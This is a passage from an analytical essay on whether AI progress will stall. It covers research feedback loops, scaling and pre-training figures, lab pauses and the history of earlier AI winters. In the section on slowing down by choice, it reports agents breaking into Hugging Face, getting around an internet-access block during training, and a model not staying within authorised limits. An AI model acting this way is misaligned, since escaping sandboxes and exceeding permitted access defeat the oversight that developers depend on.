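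The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, the number of points models gain on the Epoch index when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

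To estimate the actual figure, they took two Claude models from February 2025 and spring 2026 that stood 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity by the end of that period, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

so each point was worth about 9%. The authors think that even this is too high, since the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

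Naam (2026) is more doubtful, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. 15% is less than twice 9%, but the answer depends heavily on how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey in which technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. If 1.4 were right for AI researchers, each point would be worth only about 2%, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger.

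Newer figures point the other way. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Since 1.15⁵ is about 2, a real doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model were less than five index points better. Informal polls deserve little weight, but these sums show how uncertain the estimate is. A July note for METR (2026), written by two of the paper's authors, does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

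Both replies concern an explosion, which requires much more than avoiding a plateau does. On the 9% estimate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. A 1% improvement from new staff or chips then leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Such a loop fades if the outside inputs stop growing, but while they grow it more than doubles their effect. Naam himself expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Similarly, Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of what is coming, not its direction.

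### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training has two necessary parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each part takes half the compute and AI cuts its part tenfold, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. A hundredfold cut raises the gain only to 1.98-fold. However good the AI becomes, the gain can't exceed twofold until somebody improves the other part.

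*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. The AI models started from one of the later records, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents' contributions have so far been small. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of published research, found systems that keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but no reliable acceleration.

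METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Where the succession could fail

AI's shift from pre-training to reasoning training succeeded, but one success is little evidence that the next shift will. Similar shifts have worked less well in other technologies. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off at a few gigahertz around 2005. Chipmakers switched to putting several processors on one chip, which helped programs that could split up their work but helped others much less.

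The change to reasoning training was also unusually easy, because the new method built on pre-trained models and so started with the abilities they already had. Adding images or sound to an existing chatbot has the same advantage. LeCun's world models lack it because they depart from the language models that customers now use. Someone has to fund them during the years when they do worse at most of what customers want. If investors lost patience with AI in general, they would probably cut funding first for methods that had not led to a product.

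Multimodal models, robots and automated research could each bring further gains, but their chances of success are linked. All three need chips and investors, so a shortage of either could hold them all back, and two of them also need easy ways to tell whether an attempt succeeded. If each had an independent 50% chance of delivering in time, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The probability would be lower if the three tended to fail together.

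Automated research may not prevent a plateau, because agents may turn out to be good at refining present methods but poor at inventing new ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If the extra workers only refine present methods, they will exhaust the remaining gains sooner. At double speed, four years of gains would take two, and progress would level off two years earlier unless humans or machines had found a new approach by then.

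## The case for slower progress without a winter

AI could also keep improving, but by less each year. People who take this middle view accept much of what the sceptics say about scaling. But they expect better methods to partly offset the diminishing returns, and they think existing systems are useful enough to keep money coming in.

### The AI100 panel on scaling

The AI100 panel comes close to this position. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-member panel, which included Sara Hooker and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But new, high-quality data is running short and compute for the largest models costs too much, as Constantin reports.

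The panel expects models to move to longer reasoning. This helps more with the shortage of data than with the shortage of compute, since a model that reasons for longer also needs more chips. Smaller models partly offset this because each step of their reasoning takes less compute.

The panel does not forecast a slowdown. According to Smith, it writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five, but it leaves open whether that will happen. It has reason to be careful, because insiders in the field underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go. Wooldridge discussed this failure in a Stanford talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). The panel's judgement is also not fully independent of the arguments for a stall, because Hooker made some of them.

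### Forecasts of a slower pace

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe and only had to scale it up. He thought the field was now returning to an age of research, this time with very big computers. Research produces results less predictably than scaling, so progress might be uneven rather than steadily slow. Sutskever also thought that AI companies could earn enormous revenue even if their current approach stalled. He was less sure about profits, because each company would have to work hard to stand out from the others.

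Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of his reasoning is that developers can't keep multiplying the compute for reasoning training as they did when it was a tiny part of their budgets.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, told The Guardian in January 2026 that "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but called this "a minority scenario", according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He also warned that a wall could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace. This is also a problem for the middle view, because investors who have paid for rapid progress may leave if progress is merely slow.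 The technology analyst Benedict Evans replied that the spending makes sense even without AGI, since AI will still change advertising, search and software.

Forecasters who expect growth to flatten have often expected it too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives several examples. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The team's preferred curve flattened, but the next model released did not follow it. The essay recommends studying the process behind a trend instead of guessing where the curve will bend. Ord's forecast is based on such a process, so it deserves more weight than a fitted curve, though its date is still uncertain.

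In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined how OpenAI's models performed on real work inside the company. From June to October, the length of task they completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than implied by either extrapolations of METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. This doesn't establish a slowdown, because growth can fall short of a forecast without being slower than it was before, and four months is a short period.

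### OpenAI's pre-training figures

Less than two weeks after the panel's report, OpenAI published pre-training figures that can be compared with the panel's claim about scaling. *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts the loss of 13 pre-trained models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

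*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further new abilities at about 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

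*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning training was bringing large gains. That period fits the panel's account, but the acceleration since February fits it badly. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. If research contributed most, this may be the progress through smarter algorithms that the panel hoped for. If compute did, at least one company can still afford a kind of scaling that the panel considers too expensive.

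Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, as Mowshowitz also reports. Testing on code may distort the result. OpenAI cautions that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. Similarly, if its newest models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on this test would fall faster than their general ability rose. Results on ordinary text would help to settle whether pre-training has really sped up sevenfold, but no one has published them yet.

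### Cheap models that catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that, because of diminishing returns, developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best. They compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on training. The leader spends more every year, while the "meek" developer stays at $1,000.

Better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The paper assumes that reducible loss, the part of the error that more scaling can remove, is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.155. If R is the reducible loss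 at the start, the gap between the two models after t years is

R × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero and peaks at 24% of R after about 3.3 years, when the leader spends 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 10% of R. By then the leader has removed nearly all of its reducible loss, while the meek developer still benefits from better chips and algorithms.

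The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent is 0.057, a value from the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the gap peaks after nine or ten years. The paper also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time, although companies keep many of theirs secret.

A small gap in loss can still matter. Gundlach and colleagues show that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with many steps. If the better model gets each step right 99% of the time and the cheaper one 97%, then on a 50-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the better model succeeds about 61% of the time and the cheaper one about 22%. Customers who want an agent to work alone for hours may therefore pay a lot for a model that is only slightly better at each step.

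The paper's data are mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have been closing in on the best models at any price. This is good for customers, but it doesn't show that cheaply trained models are catching up, because a company can train a large model at great expense and then use its outputs to train a small one. When the paper compares models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appears constant or even growing. The paper describes these data as inconclusive. It also leaves open whether its model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, through which AI systems can learn things that are not in human text.

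Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months seems to support the paper, since four months is a short lead. (Open models are those whose parameters anyone can download.) But the paper's model implies that the meek developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss narrows. After ten years, it has only reached the level that the leader reached after about five. A steady lag of four months would instead mean that the effective compute of open developers is growing as fast as the leaders' own. At the paper's growth rates, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of only

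14^(1/3) ≈ 2.4

in effective compute. Developers that close to the leaders are not meek. They are raising their own budgets or learning from the leaders' methods and outputs, and they could do either without diminishing returns.

Still, a company with a four-month lead has little time to recover the cost of an expensive model, which is a reason to stop raising its spending. A rough estimate from the paper's growth rates is that if the leaders froze their budgets while chips and algorithms improved as before, their effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year instead of 14-fold. In the first section's imaginary model, ability is log₁₀ C. If C is effective compute, the yearly gain in ability would fall by about half, from 1.15 points to 0.59. If the leaders then permanently halved their budgets, they would have a one-time loss of another 0.3 points, or about six months of progress at the slower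 pace.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But they show how AI could keep improving after the growth in spending ends.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also slow progress on purpose, and in 2026 two of the leading companies did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, an agent got around a block on internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal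 tests, Reuters reported.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend), according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

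These pauses are not evidence of a technical limit. At a technical limit, more compute brings little or no improvement, whereas a pause only delays the use of more compute. Both can flatten a chart of ability over time, but only a technical limit flattens a chart of ability against effective compute. The companies' stated reasons for pausing also suggest that they expect large gains, since a model barely better than the last would bring few new dangers.

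A company could cite safety to hide a disappointing model, but later releases offer a partial check. GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems, so OpenAI was still making gains. Anthropic's next model will provide another check if pre-training begins in January.

So far the pauses have slowed the field very little. Both companies kept releasing advanced models through the autumn, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a long time for one company in a race, but a plateau as defined here takes about two years.

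A wider agreement could have a larger effect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI systems better. If every leading developer observed such limits for two years, progress could plateau even though more scaling would have improved their systems.

Amodei's proposal is milder, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to research future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every 120 days and could not start on the next until the wait was over, each cycle would take 180 to 210 days, slowing progress by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because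 researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

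## How the earlier AI winters came about

Slower progress leads to an AI winter only if funders cut their support for research. This happened several times between the 1960s and the 1990s, in the United States, Britain and Japan. Historians usually group these cuts into two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, with some smaller episodes beforehand. The cuts had different causes, and disappointing technology was seldom the only one.

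### The translation machine of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate texts in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

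The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items. The demonstration used more than 60 sentences. The usual figure is 49, which Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces to an article that the linguist Paul Garvin published years later.

The Russian stem *ugl-* shows how the rules worked. It can mean "coal" or "angle", and the dictionary listed both, with a code that made the machine check the next item. The ending *-a* carried a code that selected "angle", while *-ya* selected "coal". The ending *-a* also had its own translation, "of", which another rule moved in front of the noun to give "of angle". For every rule, the machine checked only neighbouring items and chose between at most two translations.

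The computer did apply these rules, but Garvin had written many of them to suit the chosen sentences. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. The New York Herald Tribune reported a forecast that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times the rules. But a larger vocabulary also brings more meanings for each word. If every word in a 12-word sentence has two possible translations, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. With five translations each, there are about 244 million. Choosing among them often takes some knowledge of the subject.

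Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money, and it did. In 1956 Georgetown received CIA funds through a National Science Foundation grant and built a team of more than twenty researchers. Within a few months, the team had abandoned the 1954 coding method.

### Why the American government stopped paying for translation

By 1963 the three main sponsors of machine translation research, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, wanted independent advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no one had translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that no one was about to.

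In one study available to the committee, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations, and they took 21% longer. Editing the translations reduced the comprehension gap to 13% but added to the cost. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government service, did better and faster work for only $16, though that price was per 1,000 English words.

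There was also no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee wondered why anyone would spend large sums on mechanising a small and badly paid trade. Machine translation lost its funding partly because human translators were already available and cheaper. The same technology might have kept its sponsors if translators had been scarce, and the committee admitted that a pressing need could have changed its attitude.

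The $20 million often mentioned in accounts of this episode is roughly what the three agencies had spent over the previous decade ($19,806,696 by the committee's count), not the amount they cut. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks that American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the total includes work abroad, a linguistics project only loosely related to translation and, probably, a lot of computer equipment.

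The committee wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the average of about $2 million a year that the agencies had spent on translation. The academy printed his proposal at the front of the report because some of its members feared that readers would otherwise take the report as a reason to end all such research.

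Even so, substantial American funding for machine translation disappeared for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in Science soon after the report, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation. But the decline was more gradual than is often claimed. According to Hutchins, Georgetown had received no funding since 1963 and two other projects had closed in 1962, while the University of Texas continued until 1975.

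Hutchins agrees that the translations were too poor to justify their cost, but he faults some of the committee's evidence. The committee printed samples from four newer systems beside sentences from 1954 and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had prepared, while the newer systems were translating an unprepared article about space biology, and two of them were still prototypes. The committee also ran an experiment in which translators edited machine output. Eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw little difference, but the report's main text dwelt on the complaints. Because the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, its findings had little bearing on other languages or customers, and researchers in Europe and Japan continued to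 make progress.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's cuts began with a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research, commissioned the report in 1972 and published it the following year with comments from other scientists. Some accounts wrongly say that Parliament requested it. The council was partly reacting to quarrels inside the University of Edinburgh's AI department, one of the largest in Britain.

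Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. Category B, which he called the bridge between the two, was mainly the building of robots with general abilities. He saw some success in automation and in the study of the brain, but he considered the robots a failure. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would give up on category B.

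His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a robot can take any of 10 actions at each step, and its computer can check 1,000 complete plans a second. Checking every possible plan would then take:

3 steps: 10³ plans, 1 second
6 steps: 10⁶ plans, about 17 minutes
12 steps: 10¹² plans, about 32 years

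A computer ten times as fast extends the plan by one step. The longest plan the robot can search in a fixed time therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power, just as ability does in the first section's imaginary model. A method can work well on a toy problem of three steps and be useless on a real one of twelve.

Knowledge of the problem can make the search much shorter. If the programmers know enough to rule out all but three actions at each step, a 12-step search covers 3¹² = 531,441 plans and takes about nine minutes. But Lighthill argued that programmers had to supply such knowledge by hand, and that knowledge supplied for one kind of problem did not carry over to the next. He thought this was why AI had succeeded only in narrow fields.

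On 9 May 1973 Lighthill defended his view at the Royal Institution in London, in a debate the BBC broadcast as "The general purpose robot is a mirage". Donald Michie of Edinburgh, John McCarthy of Stanford and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. McCarthy later objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. This was true, but it did not answer the charge that they had found no general way around it.

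Chess shows that each side was partly right. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already considered. In the best case, this leaves about 86,000 positions, with no loss of accuracy. When Lighthill wrote, chess programs played no better than amateurs. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat Kasparov 24 years later. Better algorithms and faster machines can therefore let programs search much further ahead, although the number of positions still grows exponentially. But this kind of pruning works for games with exact rules, and it did much less for a robot in a cluttered room, where nobody could list the possible moves.

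The British government relied on Lighthill's report when it ended support for AI at most universities. The council had published replies by Michie and others alongside Lighthill's text, but his review still did so much damage because British researchers had few other sources of funding. Research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, and did not revive on a large scale until 1983.

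### DARPA's change of policy

The largest sponsor of AI research in the United States was the Defense Department's research agency, called ARPA until 1972 and DARPA since. In the 1960s it gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in "funding people, not projects", and his immediate successors let leading researchers such as Marvin Minsky and McCarthy spend the money much as they liked.

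In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded by the Defense Department to relate directly to a military purpose. The law covered every field of science and was not a response to AI's progress. But it hit AI hard, because the leading American laboratories depended on the department's funding and much of their work had no immediate use. Researchers now had to promise specific military products, such as autonomous tanks. By 1974 most of them found money hard to get.

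The new policy also made failure easier to see. When an agency orders a product instead of paying talented people to explore without a deadline, it can check whether the product has been delivered. An early example was DARPA's speech-understanding programme, which began in 1971 and gave several teams five years to build systems that could recognise speech from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time.

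DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Its designers avoided a combinatorial explosion by deciding in advance which sentences it would accept. With 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁵ possible five-word sequences, but only about 24 million if the permitted sentences allow just 30 words at each point. This made the problem manageable, but Harpy could not understand a speaker who used a different word order.

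Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, writes that DARPA felt it had been duped and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The teams demonstrated their final systems in 1976, so the cancellation can't have ended the whole programme at once. DARPA's Ron Ohlander gave a milder account at a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He said the agency had sacrificed speech research to make room for newer projects and had kept most of its AI programme. Ohlander had not been there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him, and he had an interest in reassuring an audience that depended on his agency.

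The roboticist Hans Moravec put much of the blame on researchers. He said they had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. An agency comparing proposals may choose an extravagant one over a modest one, even if everyone in the field would be better off with modest ones.

The funding for speech research proved useful later. Commercial speech-recognition products used methods that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had helped develop, and by 2001, long after the contract had ended, the market was worth an estimated $4 billion.

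### What *Perceptrons* proved

Research on neural networks also collapsed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify its inputs, and predicted that it might eventually translate languages. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such networks cannot do.

The best-known example needs only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A perceptron multiplies them by adjustable weights and outputs 1 if

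w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where θ is a threshold. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0 the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. No amount of training can help, because there are no correct weights to find.

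The book extended this kind of result to pictures. For instance, a perceptron can tell whether the number of dots in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its components takes input from every point of the image. A network of small local detectors can't do this, however many it has.

All this applies to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the two-input problem easily. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is active and the second is not. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they had no practical way to train such a network, because when the output was wrong they could not tell which of the inner weights to change. Backpropagation, which developers now use for this, became widely known only in 1986. Minsky and Papert had guessed, without proving it, that networks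 with more layers would be no more fruitful, and this turned out to be badly wrong.

The book probably sped up a decline that also had other causes. Programs that manipulated symbols had proved theorems and solved puzzles since the 1950s, so funders had what looked like a better alternative to neural networks. Neural network researchers struggled to get large grants for more than a decade afterwards. The book's theorems were correct and identified a real limit of the networks that people could train at the time, but it was a mistake to treat this as a limit of the whole approach.

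### Haigh's objection

The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter. In a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, he looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, usually considered the depths of the winter, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, compared with about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half over those nine years.

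These numbers are strong evidence against a general loss of interest in AI. They are also consistent with the pattern of the cuts, which fell on the largest laboratories and projects. Those laboratories had dominated the field in the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s they employed only a small share of the people working in it.

Haigh's membership figures are much weaker evidence about funding. A student or a programmer in industry could join a society for a few dollars, without a research grant. If the number of researchers tripled while total funding stayed the same, funding per researcher would fall by two-thirds, and researchers would feel poor even as the field grew. An American society's membership is also weak evidence about Britain, where the cuts were deepest. The figures therefore do not disprove the cuts. But if an AI winter means a lasting fall in both funding and interest, as defined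 in the first section, the American 1970s meet only the funding condition, and only for some of the field.

### The boom in expert systems

Funding returned in the early 1980s, this time largely from companies buying expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. For example, a rule might add a cabinet to an order if the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it. The builders interviewed experts and wrote down what they knew, rather than searching for a general theory of intelligence. The rules addressed the combinatorial explosion by limiting the program to a few possibilities.

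XCON, also called R1, was the model for the industry. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon developed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which parts each computer needed. By one estimate, it saved the company $40 million over six years.

By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on in-house AI departments. XCON saved a little under $7 million a year, so recovering that spending through savings alone would have taken about 150 systems as successful as XCON, and hardly any were. At the 1984 panel, an audience member said he could see no expert systems in successful use apart from XCON and asked for examples. McDermott named several, but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved.

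Governments were also spending heavily, largely in response to one another. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Britain responded in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million by 1985 on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Because fear of Japan motivated so much of this spending, a disappointment there could weaken the case for spending elsewhere.

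### The warning of 1984

The panel met in Austin, Texas, at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to discuss whether expectations were too high. The transcript by McDermott and colleagues differs from many later accounts, which say that Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott warned business there of a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders.

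Drew McDermott, also of Yale, described an "AI Winter". He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed because its autonomous vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every start-up went bankrupt and the big companies lost interest. Nobody would then be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this a worst case and thought even a milder version was unlikely. He wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

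Schank feared a collapse, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, he argued, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department, and government support would suffer too. He also worried that good researchers were leaving science to build products. An official at the agency had told him that it had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

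John McDermott disagreed with the premise. He considered four inflated expectations, including the beliefs that expert systems are easy to build and that they never make mistakes. In each case, he thought disappointed customers would become better informed and would keep paying as long as a fair share of projects proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little without bursting.

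Ohlander correctly expected a shake-out among makers of machines and expert systems. He also believed that government funding would hold and probably grow, but he was wrong about his own agency. Drew McDermott's worst case was fairly close to what happened, although it took nearer eight years than five. The panellists disagreed about whether expectations were too high. Ohlander saw few unrealistic hopes within the government, and John McDermott found that the people who might pay for AI systems were mostly cautious. Schank complained that expectations were too low, meaning that researchers had forgotten how much of the science was still to be done.

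### The fall of the Lisp machines

The first big collapse, in 1987, was in hardware. AI researchers in the United States mostly wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it fast. Then Sun Microsystems and others released powerful general-purpose workstations, and software firms such as Lucid wrote versions of Lisp for them. By 1987 some desktop computers from Apple and IBM were also powerful enough to compete. The specialized Lisp computer industry, worth half a billion dollars, lost its market in about a year.

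General-purpose machines can overtake specialised ones because they sell in greater numbers, which pays for faster improvement. Suppose a Lisp machine starts out four times as fast as a workstation, but its speed doubles every three years while the workstation's doubles every 18 months. After six years, the Lisp machine is four times as fast as it was and the workstation is sixteen times as fast, so the two run at the same speed. The workstation is also cheaper and runs other software.

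Customers could go on running AI programs on other machines, so the crash was not evidence against the programs themselves. But it hurt the field because the makers of Lisp machines were among the best-known AI companies, and investors who lost money on them had little reason to distinguish between the hardware and AI itself. By the early 1990s, most of the commercial Lisp companies had failed, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the business.

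### Brittle systems and the cost of upkeep

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they could make absurd mistakes on cases their developers had not foreseen. A human expert who reads that a patient is 300 years old suspects a typing error, but a program without a rule for that situation accepts the number and continues. Developers could add a rule, but they could not anticipate everything that might go wrong in the real world.

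The systems also could not learn, so people had to update them whenever the facts changed. XCON needed new rules each time Digital changed its products, and every new rule could conflict with an old one. A system with 1,000 rules contains about 500,000 pairs, and one with 10,000 rules contains about 50 million. Most pairs do not interact, but someone has to know which ones do. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain. The early savings were real, but they came before most of the maintenance costs. Expert systems remained useful in a few special fields.

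### The end of the government programmes

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative lost much of its AI funding after Jack Schwartz took over the agency's computing office in 1987. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and wanted to concentrate on the most promising technologies, which in his view did not include AI. People in the programme also complained of poor communication and organisation. A different director might have cut less, since the agency had strongly supported the same work three years earlier.

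Some of the work that survived did well. In the 1991 Gulf War the American armed forces used DART, an AI program that planned the transport of troops and supplies. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had repaid everything the agency had invested in AI over thirty years. DARPA was assessing its own spending, but the claim suggests that a programme's value may be hard to judge in the years when it looks like a failure.

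Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals. Its engineers had built special parallel computers for logical reasoning, but these lost their advantage over ordinary machines, much as Lisp machines had. Governments and companies had started several AI programmes at around the same time for similar reasons, and their confidence in these programmes also fell at around the same time.

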